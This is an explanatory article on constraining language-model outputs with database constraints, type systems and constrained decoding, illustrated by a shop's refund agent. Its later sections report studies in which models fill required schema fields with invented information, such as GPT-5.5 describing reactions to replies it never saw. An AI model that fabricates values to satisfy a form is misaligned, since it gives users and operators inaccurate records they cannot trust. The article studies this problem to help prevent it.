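# What database integrity constraints and type systems can teach about constraining AI outputs

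## How databases, type systems and language models work

An integrity constraint is a rule that a database enforces on its own contents, for example that a price must be positive or that every order must belong to a customer on file. A type system enforces rules on computer programs. Before a program runs, the type system rejects it if it might misuse data, for example by adding a number to a truth value. Both techniques took their modern form in the 1970s. In both, a program compares the data or code with a written condition and gives the same answer every time.

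Language models now fill in database records, call other software and issue payments, and engineers have begun to apply techniques from databases and type systems to the models' outputs. A *constraint* is a condition that data or an output must meet, written in a form a machine can evaluate. A *check* is the program that evaluates the constraint and accepts or rejects the data or output. *Semantic correctness* means that an output is true, or does what its user meant, and an output can pass many checks without having it.

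### Tables, keys and constraints

A relational database keeps its data in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a manual page for a widely used open-source database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and every column holds one type of data. Take a small shop with two customers, Ana and Ben. Its customers table has a row for each of them, and its orders table has three rows:

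| order_id | customer | total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Ana | $100 |
| 8 | Ana | $40 |
| 9 | Ben | $100 |

A further table lists what the orders contained: two lamps at $50 each on order 7, a book on order 8.

Codd proposed this design, along with the vocabulary of keys, in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970). A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose value identifies exactly one row. In the orders table, order_id can be a primary key, but customer cannot because Ana appears twice. A foreign key is a column whose values are primary keys of another table. The customer column is a foreign key if the shop identifies its customers by name.

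SQL, the language for querying and changing relational databases, lets a designer attach constraints to a table. The simplest is a column's data type. An integer column, for example, holds only whole numbers. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* describes types as too coarse for many applications, because a price should be positive and no standard type accepts only positive numbers. A CHECK constraint can require this with an expression such as price > 0, or compare two columns of the same row, as in price > discounted_price. NOT NULL makes a value compulsory. A CHECK such as price > 0 doesn't, because comparing a missing value with a number gives neither true nor false, and CHECK accepts that result. UNIQUE prevents two rows from sharing a value, and a primary key combines UNIQUE and NOT NULL. A FOREIGN KEY requires a value in one table to match a row in another, so an order can't refer to a product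 that is missing from the products table. When a write violates any of these constraints, the database raises an error instead of storing the row.

That set is smaller than the theory calls for. One of Codd's later rules for relational databases requires integrity constraints to be stored in the database's own catalog, not in the programs that use it (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026, *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*). The SQL standard has had a command for arbitrary rules across tables since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system, Oracle 26ai, that supports it, with significant limitations. Keys and single-row CHECKs can't express even a modest rule, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor, because checking it requires counting rows. Such rules take a lot of computation to enforce, and over the years most of them moved from the database into application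 code.

Codd also noted that a violated constraint reveals little about what is wrong. He defined consistency as a property of the stored values at one instant, regardless of how they got there. In his example, a database has the rule that a supplier serves a department exactly when it supplies some project of that department. A user records that supplier 2 serves department 5, but the database has no record of that supplier supplying any of the department's projects. The entry may be a mistake, or it may be right and the project not yet entered. The system normally cannot determine which without information from a person. A false entry that satisfies every rule is even harder to catch, because it violates no constraint.

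IBM's *Semantic integrity* (2020) uses the term to mean that a value lies within the set allowed for its column, such as a quantity of at least one. A quantity of 3 has semantic integrity in this sense even if the customer ordered 2, which makes the value semantically incorrect.

### Types

Types constrain the programs that handle data. *Type Systems* (Cardelli, 2004) defines a type as an upper bound on the range of values a variable can take while a program runs. A variable of type Boolean may hold only true or false, so if x is Boolean, the expression "not x" makes sense in every run. A type checker reads the text of the program before it runs, works out the type of each expression, and rejects the program if an operation could receive a value of the wrong type.

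A type system's guarantee can be a mathematical theorem. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved for a small language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", which means only that no run will add an integer to a truth value or cause any other type error. The theorem is valuable because it covers every run on every input, whereas a test covers only the runs somebody thought to try.

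Type checking leaves many faults undetected. Cardelli notes that type systems do not normally prevent division by zero, and most languages that check types before a program runs must still check, while it runs, whether it reads past the end of a list. An ordinary type checker also accepts a program that subtracts a discount twice, because the result is still a number.

Type checkers also reject some programs that would have run correctly. In Cardelli's account, "ill typed" may mean that a program misbehaves or only that the checker could not guarantee that it behaves. Milner's example is a function that takes an operation and a pair of values and applies the operation to both values. If the operation is "reverse a list" and the pair is a list of numbers and a list of words, reversing each list is harmless, but Milner's system rejects the program because it requires both members of the pair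 to have the same type. Milner conceded that some useful expressions fall outside the system and was unsure how much programmers would miss them. In exchange, programmers get checking that an algorithm can carry out and whose result they can easily predict. Cardelli expects both of any type system, and arbitrary formal specifications offer neither.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it adds "all",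 the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The system repeats this process until the answer is complete. It produces database records and commands to other programs in the same way as poems.

No step in the loop enforces a format. Suppose the text so far is the beginning of a record in JSON, a common format for named fields and their values, and a number should come next. A good model puts nearly all its probability on digits, but the rest goes to other tokens, such as a quotation mark or a dollar sign, and random sampling occasionally picks one of them.

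Always taking the most probable token does not solve the problem, because that token may be wrong. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models this way on 14 tasks. Each task came with a schema, a machine-readable description of a record's required fields and their types. Two models met the schema on 11 of the 14 tasks, two on 13, and one on all 14. For a receipt, two of the models wrote prices as quoted text or with a dollar sign where the schema required a plain number.

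Larger models rarely break the required format, but they get the values wrong much more often. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4, the top scorer overall, met the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the right answer exactly. Under exact matching, "United States" gets no credit when the answer is "American". Partial credit for overlapping words raises the figure to 86.9%, which still leaves much of the gap. The team also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever it could, so a deployed system might do better.

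The falsehoods have a statistical cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look at the first phase of training, which fits a model's probabilities to a huge body of text. They assume, generously, that this text contains no errors at all, and show that a well-fitted model should still be expected to produce some. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and try this on an even mixture of true statements and random errors. If the labels are wrong at a rate c, then the share of errors in what the model itself writes is at least

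2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with actual frequencies, a quantity that should be small after this phase of training.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern that a model could learn, so c is large for anyone whose birthday never appeared in the training text. When asked for such a birthday, the model writes a date that looks just like a real one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished this phase to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

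A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would fit the training text very badly. Later phases of training could encourage more of this caution. According to Kalai and colleagues, they mostly discourage it, because the usual tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing gives a better expected score.

### A refund request, and four places for a check

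Suppose the shop uses an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as database writes or payments, to handle refunds. Ana emails that one of her lamps arrived broken. The agent must add a record to the refunds table with four fields: order_id, amount, reason and policy_clause. The correct record has order 7, $50 and "damaged". The agent has to work out that the lamps were on order 7 and that one of the two lamps accounts for half the order's total, and it has to find the relevant clause in the shop's refund policy. The refunds table has no constraints yet, so the database would also accept a record that pays out $100 on Ben's order 9.

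A check could stop a bad record at any of four points, the earliest of which is during generation. In constrained decoding, before the model draws each token, a program removes every candidate that would break a constraint. With this technique, all five models in Chavan's tests scored 100% on form.

A check that runs after generation can examine the complete text. In Singh and colleagues' scoring, a program first tries to parse the answer as JSON, then compares the result with the schema. An answer that fails either test gets no credit for its contents. A shop could use the same two steps to reject the assistant's record or ask for another.

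A check that runs before an action can take into account what the agent has already done. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes guards, which examine an output before anyone uses it, from monitors, which examine each action of a running program and can stop it. The difference matters for refunds because two identical records for the same broken lamp may each look valid, and only a check with access to the earlier payment can detect the duplicate.

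A database can evaluate its constraints at each statement or at the commit, when it makes a group of writes permanent. A later check can raise an alarm or start a repair but cannot necessarily undo the write. Kalumin and Deshpande consider the database the last point at which a system can reliably stop a violating write, whatever its source. To support this, they asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write SQL for updates that fell under six rules the database did not enforce. In 60 trials where the prompt did not mention the rules, neither model added a check, which is unsurprising because the models had not been told what to look for. When the prompt spelled out all six rules, 4 of 60 responses still contained no check, and 40 contained a condition that skipped the write when a rule was broken but gave the caller no error.

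### Sound, permissive and exact checks

A check can fail by letting a violation through or by blocking something harmless. Amer and colleagues call a check *sound* if it lets no violation through, *permissive* if it blocks nothing that is allowed, and *exact* if it is both sound and permissive.

It is easy to make a check sound or permissive if it doesn't have to be both. Suppose a price must be greater than zero. A check that rejects every price is sound, and one that accepts every price is permissive. More realistic checks can fail in the same two ways. One that accepts only whole numbers from 1 upward is sound because it rejects zero and all negative numbers, but it also rejects a valid price of $4.98. One that only looks for a minus sign is permissive because it accepts every positive price in ordinary notation, but it also accepts 0. Checking whether the number is greater than zero is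 exact, because it accepts every valid price and rejects every invalid one.

Milner's type checker is sound but not permissive. It rules out every type error, but it also rejects some good programs. For many purposes this is reasonable, because a programmer can rewrite a rejected program. It is less reasonable for a refund assistant whose check rejects honest claims, because the customer who bears the consequences cannot see the rule.

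An exact check shows only that a value satisfies the constraint as written. For example, a check that price > 0 accepts a price of $5 for a lamp that sells at $50, because $5 is greater than zero.

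## Enforcing schemas and types while the model writes

Constrained decoding checks text while the model generates it. Suppose the shop writes a JSON schema that requires the four fields of a refund record in a fixed order. The order_id is a whole number, the amount is a number with optional cents, the reason is either "damaged" or "delivery late", and the policy_clause is free text. A program can enforce all of this during generation if it can work out after each token which tokens may come next.

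### From a schema to a mask

The program first turns the schema into an automaton. A finite automaton, as Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, define it, has a set of states, a starting state, some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It accepts a text if reading the text from the starting state ends in an accepting state. For the amount field, take the rule "one or more digits, then optionally a point and exactly two more digits". Five states are enough (JSON's ban on leading zeros would need one more):

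| State | Example of the text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a digit |
| 1 | 50 | a digit, a point, or the end of the number |
| 2 | 50. | a digit |
| 3 | 50.0 | a digit |
| 4 | 50.00 | the end of the number |

Similar automata for the other fields, joined by the fixed text between them, make up one automaton for the whole record. The shop can build it once and reuse it for every refund. A finite automaton cannot keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it has a fixed number of states. For nested data, a program uses a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, and keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Dang and Ermon list Outlines as built on finite automata, and XGrammar and Guidance as built on context-free grammars.

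During generation, the program keeps track of the current state. A token often contains several characters, so the program follows each candidate token through the automaton character by character. From state 0, the token "50" leads to state 1, while a dollar sign leads nowhere. A token is legal if an accepting state is still reachable after it, which means that some valid completion exists. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one again:

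P′(t) = P(t) / Z if t is legal, and P′(t) = 0 otherwise

where P(t) is the model's own probability for token t and Z is the total probability of the legal tokens. Finally it draws a token from P′, moves to the new state and repeats.

Suppose the model is about to write the amount of Ana's refund, and it gives "50" a probability of 0.70, a dollar sign 0.15, a quotation mark 0.10 and "100" 0.05. Only the two numbers are legal, so Z is 0.75. After masking, "50" has a probability of 0.93 and "100" has 0.07. The probabilities of the right and wrong amounts have grown in the same proportion, because the automaton contains no information about the price of a lamp.

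The record will match the schema if generation finishes, even if the model is poor. If the model reaches its length limit first, the output is only the beginning of a valid record, and a parser will reject it.

The method also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and Dang and Ermon show that masking each position separately can then let invalid output through. For example, if the output must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so each mask allows a point, and a model that fills the two positions independently can produce "..". Their algorithm instead samples all positions jointly from the combinations that the automaton accepts. On a function-calling benchmark, it raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% and added less than 5% to the running time.

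### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking guarantees valid outputs, but it can change which valid output the model tends to produce. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the only legal second token is x. The model gives x a probability of 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. With masking, the model produces ax 90% of the time, even though without masking bx is ten times as likely as ax (0.09 versus 0.009).

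Without a mask, the model writes "ax" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "bx" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. All its other outputs are invalid, so "ax" should make up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, of the valid outputs. A mask allows both "a" and "b" as first tokens because each has a valid completion, so the model still picks "a" 90% of the time. The mask then allows only "x", so the model writes "ax" 90% of the time.

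The same thing can happen in a refund record. Ana's lamp arrived broken, and the model may start the reason with "delivery" because "delivery damage" is a likely phrase. The shop has no code for "delivery damage", and the only legal continuation after "delivery" is "late". The record then gives the wrong reason, even though the model assigned "delivery late" a very low probability.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes what a correct sampler would need. Let c(w) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text w, produces a valid output. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to the model's probability for that token multiplied by c for the text including it. In the example, this gives weights of 0.9 × 0.01 for a and 0.1 × 0.9 for b, which restores the 9%. Masking replaces c with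 1 whenever any valid completion exists, however improbable. Usually c can't be computed exactly because it depends on every possible continuation.

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The model writes freely, and a program discards every invalid output until a valid one appears. The surviving outputs have exactly the right distribution, but finding one can take many attempts, about ten on average in the example. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for SQLite test files that met a detailed grammar, 2 of 500 attempts were valid. But for a model that already follows a schema in 99% of its records, one attempt is nearly always enough.

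A method called ASAp starts from the masked distribution and lowers its estimates of c as earlier samples run into dead ends. It converges to the correct distribution, but this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those from plain masking.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a third method, based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that reach a target distribution through a series of small random changes. Their sampler starts with a masked output, keeps a randomly chosen beginning of it, and regenerates the rest under the mask. It then accepts the new version w′ in place of the old version w with probability

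min{1, P(w′) q(w | w′) / (P(w) q(w′ | w))}

where P is the model's own probability for a whole output and q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Every version along the way is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards the correct one.

In the simplest variant, the sampler regenerates the whole output at each step. In the example, it always accepts a change from "ax" to "bx" but accepts the reverse only once in 90 proposals. In the long run, "ax" makes up the correct 9% of outputs. After ten steps, though, it still makes up about 34%, and every step requires another generation. In the experiments, ten steps of this variant brought the samples about five times closer, by a standard measure, to the correct distribution than masking did. The method was also useful in software testing, where varied inputs matter. Test files from the best variant exercised 33.7%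 of SQLite's code branches, against 28.3% for files from plain masking. Ten generations may be too many for a business that needs only one record per email.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Researchers have also disputed whether a required format makes a model worse at the task itself. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy fell when models had to give structured answers, and many later papers blamed the mask. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write freely. In the provider's JSON mode it solved 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant in that test. The largest drop, to 34%, came from a long instruction in the prompt to follow a JSON schema.

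In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two causes separately by giving models the same format-requesting prompt with and without masking. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered in free text and reformatted its answer in a second step, or when it could reason at length before answering. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly under enforced formats other than JSON, and lost 59 points in mathematics when it had to write XML.

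The newest study goes further. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The argument is short. Masking divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by the total Z at that step. No Z exceeds 1, so the probability of the whole answer can only stay the same or rise:

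P′(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) ≥ P(correct answer)

Their experimental results were consistent with the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of several names, and a second step extracted the answer from the completed reasoning. Masking the second step raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points. The proof does not cover a mask on the reasoning itself. Such a mask may exclude good or bad lines of reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues regard its effect as indeterminate in general.

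This theorem and the distortion described above can both hold in the same example. Suppose "bx" is the correct answer, and the model writes it 9% of the time without a mask and 10% of the time with one. The mask has helped slightly, but it has also raised the wrong answer "ax" from 0.9% to 90%. That valid but wrong answer has replaced nearly all the invalid outputs, which made up about 90% of the total without the mask and which a parser would have caught. A measure of accuracy that counts invalid outputs as errors, as Nguyen and colleagues' does, reflects only the small gain in correct answers. The change matters for a refund assistant because a rejected record leads to another attempt, while a well-formed wrong one leads to a payment.

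The scoring rules probably explain part of the remaining disagreement too. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted outputs, so they gave free decoding credit for some answers that Nguyen and colleagues would have marked wrong. This left less room for masking to improve the score. Both sets of results support letting the model reason in free text and applying the mask only to the final record.

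### From grammar to types

A grammar can ensure that a program has its brackets in the right places, but most compile errors in generated code are type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that 94% of compile errors came from failed type checks and only 6% from syntax.

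An ordinary type checker examines finished programs, but constrained decoding must check unfinished ones. Suppose the variable num holds a number and the model has just written "parseInt(num". Closing the bracket here would be a type error because parseInt takes text, but the model can still add ".toString()" to convert the number to text. The check must therefore determine whether some continuation of the expression has the required type.

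Mündler and colleagues built a "prefix automaton", in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state. So if the automaton can process an unfinished program, a well-typed completion exists. Besides grammatical information, its states record the names defined so far, their types, and the type that the current expression must have.

A program decides which continuations of num to allow by searching a graph whose points are types and whose connections are operations. It starts at "number". The operation toString leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", which is the goal. The search marks the types it has visited to avoid loops. Some chains of operations produce ever more complicated types, so the search also abandons the most complicated ones to ensure that it stops. It may therefore miss a route and forbid a well-typed program, which makes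 the check, like Milner's type checker, sound but not permissive.

A version that ran this search for every token in the vocabulary exceeded a five-minute limit on every problem. The faster version draws a token, checks it, and draws again if the check fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems.

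For programs written from a description, type constraints reduced compile errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect check of syntax alone would have removed 9% and 5%. Because their tool covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures. The figures therefore don't show whether the constraints would have harmed programs that already compiled. Some errors also remained because generation never finished. In one case, the check steered a model away from an operation that did not exist, and the model then added one conversion after another until it reached the length limit.

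The effect on functional correctness, meaning whether a program passes its tests, was much smaller. The share of programs that passed rose in relative terms by 3.5% for programs written from a description and by 5.0% for translations from Python. Most of these programs already compiled, and their remaining faults were not type errors. The rise was 37% when the task was to repair programs, because none of them compiled to begin with.

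### Building types into generation, or explaining the error

A mask does not change the model's understanding of types. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in Java. CodeT5, a small model, had to write a program that returned the first odd number in a list, and it used a variable that did not exist. Type constraints ruled that out, but the model then wrote a well-typed program that was still wrong. The correct expression relied on an automatic conversion between two kinds of integer. The model gave that expression a low probability, possibly because it had not learned the conversion rule.

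In TyFlow, the system built by Huang and colleagues, the model produces a sequence of decisions about which typing rule to apply instead of writing program text. To write a function call, for example, it chooses the rule for calls, then produces a function and an argument of the type that the function takes. The finished sequence determines both the program and a proof that it is well typed. Huang and colleagues prove that every sequence gives a well-typed program and that every well-typed program has a sequence, so the method is exact with respect to the typing rules they implemented. However, the model needs retraining on the new notation, and they tested only a model with 220 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

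*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that needs no retraining and no access to the model's probabilities, which most providers of closed models do not release. It works with Rust, a language with strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data and when. A tool completes the unfinished code with placeholders that fit any type and passes the result to the standard Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and starts again.

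The error message matters because an error often has to be fixed somewhere other than where it becomes unavoidable. In the paper's example, a function takes a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message, and then starts to use the reference, which Rust forbids. A mask could only block the next character at the point of use and push the model into an unnatural continuation. The proper fix is to copy the start of the message two lines earlier, and a model that has read the error message can go back and do so.

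This check has the opposite bias to the one for TypeScript. It is designed never to reject unfinished code that has a valid completion, a property Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call "complete", but it lets some dead ends through until more code arrives. They gave computer-checked proofs of this property for a small model of Rust and argued for it feature by feature in the full language. The compiler still examines the finished file, so dead ends the check misses early do not end up in an accepted program.

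The table shows compile errors and functional correctness. The TypeScript row is for Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model in that study, on HumanEval. SuFu is a small specialised language. In the first three rows, the figure before the arrow is for a model without type constraints. In the Rust row, it is for models that already received compiler messages after each finished attempt, and the figures are averages over seven models and two tasks.

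| Method and language | Programs that fail to compile | Programs that pass their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Type-based constraints, TypeScript | 2.7% → 0.3% | 79.6% → 81.8% |
| TyFlow, SuFu | 83.1% → 0% | 24.1% → 37.9% |
| TyFlow, Java | 38.5% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 11.9% |
| Compiler messages during writing, Rust | 20.7% → 13.1% | 59.5% → 63.0% |

The last two figures in the Rust row also appear in a short online summary of *Generative Compilation*. Without any compiler messages, 65.9% of the Rust programs failed to compile, so most of the benefit came from getting compiler feedback at all, and a smaller part from getting it early. The TyFlow results come from very small test sets. TyFlow solved eight more of the 58 problems in SuFu and about one more in Java.

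In every row, the second column improves proportionally far more than the failures in the third. This is clearest for Claude Opus 4.8. When it received compiler messages while writing, all its programs for one of the two Rust tasks compiled, but 13.3% of them failed their tests. In the other task, translating programs from C, 2.6% did not compile, and about 35% compiled but failed their tests. A call to a refund function can also pass type checking and still be wrong. If the function takes an order number and an amount, both plain numbers, a call meant to refund $50 on order 7 can swap them and refund $7 on order 50 without a type error.

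### What remains wrong in a valid record

The Structured Output Benchmark of April 2026 measures the same gap for data. Singh and colleagues assembled 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from recorded meetings. Every model received the scans and recordings as text, so that scores would not depend on its ability to process images or audio. People wrote the schemas and the correct answers, and another model helped to check them. Sample reviews of the Wikipedia records suggested that about 3% still contained errors, and the team corrected those it found.

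A typical question asks whether two film directors have the same nationality. The model has to find each director's nationality in a different passage, then fill in the schema's fields with both directors and their nationalities, a true-or-false answer, and its reasoning. The main score, value accuracy, is the share of individual values that match the correct answer exactly. Of the 21 models, those with published sizes ranged from 8 billion to 358 billion parameters. Three models had no option to turn off step-by-step reasoning, so they ran at its lowest setting.

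| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Schema compliance of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Text of scanned documents | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

Most models followed the schema almost perfectly on Wikipedia text, with a median compliance of 97.5%. Compliance was less reliable on the other sources, and the weakest model met the schema for only 54% of the meeting records. An answer that breaks the schema scores zero for its values, so some value errors are caused by schema failures. These failures explain only a small part of the value errors, though. Qwen3-30B met the schema for 99.1% of the meeting records but got only 19.7% of the values right.

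Exact matching makes these results look worse than they are, partly because a list with the right items in the wrong order loses points. With partial credit for shared words, the best score on the meetings rises to 46.4%, which is still low. Many of the errors would mislead a reader. In one meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35". The field was present and had the right type, and the value was plausible.

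The main results come from models that had the schema in their prompt but no enforcement during generation. In a separate test on the meeting records, Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce the schema for three models. Compliance rose by almost ten percentage points for two Gemini models and fell by six for GPT-5.4, so provider enforcement evidently does not always guarantee compliance, as it should in theory. Some of the failures may be due to answers being cut off at the 2,048-token limit. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, and most of the wrong values remained even where enforcement worked.

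The shop's schema has the same limit. It now stops the refund assistant from writing "$50" as text, leaving out the amount, or inventing a reason code. It cannot check whether order 7 exists, because that requires looking in the orders table, and making policy_clause compulsory may even lead the model to make one up. Suppose the assistant reads Ana's email, finds order 7, and enters the order's $100 total instead of the $50 price of one lamp. The record has order 7, an amount of 100, the reason "damaged" and a policy clause. Each field has the right type, so the mask blocks nothing and Ana is refunded $50 too much.

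## Required fields and missing information

The shop's schema requires a reason for every refund and allows only "damaged" or "delivery late". Suppose Ben's whole email is "Please refund order 9". Any record that satisfies the schema will then contain a reason Ben never gave. The constraint causes this false output, and enforcing it more strictly makes the false output more likely.

### NULL and the third truth value

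SQL databases record missing information with NULL, a marker they store in place of the absent value. Codd's book *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990) explains why a special marker is necessary. The alternative was to reserve an ordinary value to mean "missing", and designers chose a different one for each column. One well-known product used zero in all numeric columns, so having no lamps in stock looked the same as not knowing how many there were. Similarly, if a table of suppliers uses "???" for an unknown city, a search for suppliers outside London returns every supplier marked "???", even though some of them may be in London.

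Codd wanted databases to handle missing data the same way in every column, using a marker that is never treated as a value. Adding 5 to a missing number, for example, gives a missing number. The book also distinguishes two reasons for missing data. A supplier's price may exist but be unknown, whereas an unmarried employee has no spouse. SQL uses NULL for both.

Missing values require a third truth value. If a person's birth date is missing, the claim that they were born after 1 January 1966 can't be evaluated as true or false, so Codd calls the result "maybe", and SQL calls it "unknown". "Unknown or true" is true, because the missing value can't change the result, but "unknown or false" remains unknown. Because the database evaluates each comparison separately, it can return "unknown" for a condition that must be true. Everyone was born before, during or after 1940, but if the birth year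 is missing, all three comparisons are unknown and so is their combination.

A CHECK accepts a row when its condition is unknown, but a query leaves such a row out. Suppose the shop copies its list of reasons into the refunds table as CHECK (reason IN ('damaged', 'delivery late')). A refund with no reason passes this check, but it won't appear in a search for refunds with the reason "damaged" or in a search for refunds with any other reason. Even CHECK (amount < 0 AND amount > 0), which no number can satisfy, accepts a missing amount.

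NOT NULL closes this gap, and PostgreSQL's manual recommends it for most columns. But the shop then can't store Ben's refund without a reason. The designer has to choose between allowing gaps in the data and pressuring whoever fills in the form to invent something. Some database theorists avoid NULL by splitting tables, as in the University of Warwick lecture slides *CS319 Missing info without NULL*. The shop could keep reasons in a separate table, with rows only for refunds whose reason it knows. Requiring a row for every refund would again pressure people to invent reasons.

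### What models write when there is no answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how language models respond to this pressure. The main test used 40 made-up social media posts, each showing its number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. One had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The model had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific description was invented.

The input and the question stayed the same across three answer formats. In the first, the model wrote two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a JSON schema in which every field had an *escape value*, a permitted value for recording that information is missing. The escape value was "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists and null for other fields. The third format was a schema with required fields and no escape values. Both schemas appeared only in the prompt, so a model could still break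 them. A program scored the JSON, and a second language model judged the prose.

Usman ran 40 trials of each of 13 models in each format, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 trials with each schema. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
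| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in 40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The format had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose trials and in all 40 trials with required fields. With required fields, it reported, for example, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

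Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but this is less clear for most of the other models. Eight of the nine open-weight models, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented reactions in at least 82% of prose trials, so required fields could not raise their rates much. Escape values helped one open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, which invented reactions in 88% of prose trials but 60% of trials with escape values. The other eight still did so in at least 92% of trials with escape values.

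Claude Haiku 4.5 never filled in the required fields and instead explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 usually refused too. These answers are honest, but software that expects JSON will treat them as a failure. Of the combinations in the table, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented values and broken formats.

Usman then used constrained decoding to enforce the schemas on five of the open models, with 40 trials per model and schema. Without escape values, the models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials, which was almost inevitable because the closed lists contained no honest answer. Escape values made an honest record possible, but all 200 records still contained invented information. None used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, although 12 used one for the level of controversy.

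Usman interprets this pattern as the models avoiding the escape value when using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that masking doesn't change the relative probabilities of legal tokens, so if a model gives "insufficient_evidence" a very low probability, it will still rarely output that value when it is legal. All five models had also invented reactions in at least 82% of prose trials.

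Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely for phi-4, which returned only nulls. This test had just ten trials per model.

### Closed lists and free text

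A second test shows which required fields led GPT-5.5 to invent information. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, and a note saying that nobody had transcribed the call. The model invented nothing when it answered in prose or had escape values, but it invented something for every ticket when the fields were required. It always chose a customer sentiment from the closed list, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. For the required quotation, it always wrote "no quote available". It invented entries for the list of complaints, which had a minimum length, in 3 of the 20 tickets.

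A model filling in a required text field can write that there is nothing to report. If the field instead takes a value from a closed list, and no value means "unknown", the model can't give a valid answer without making a claim. Text fields can still cause errors, because a program that counts customer quotations will count "no quote available" as one.

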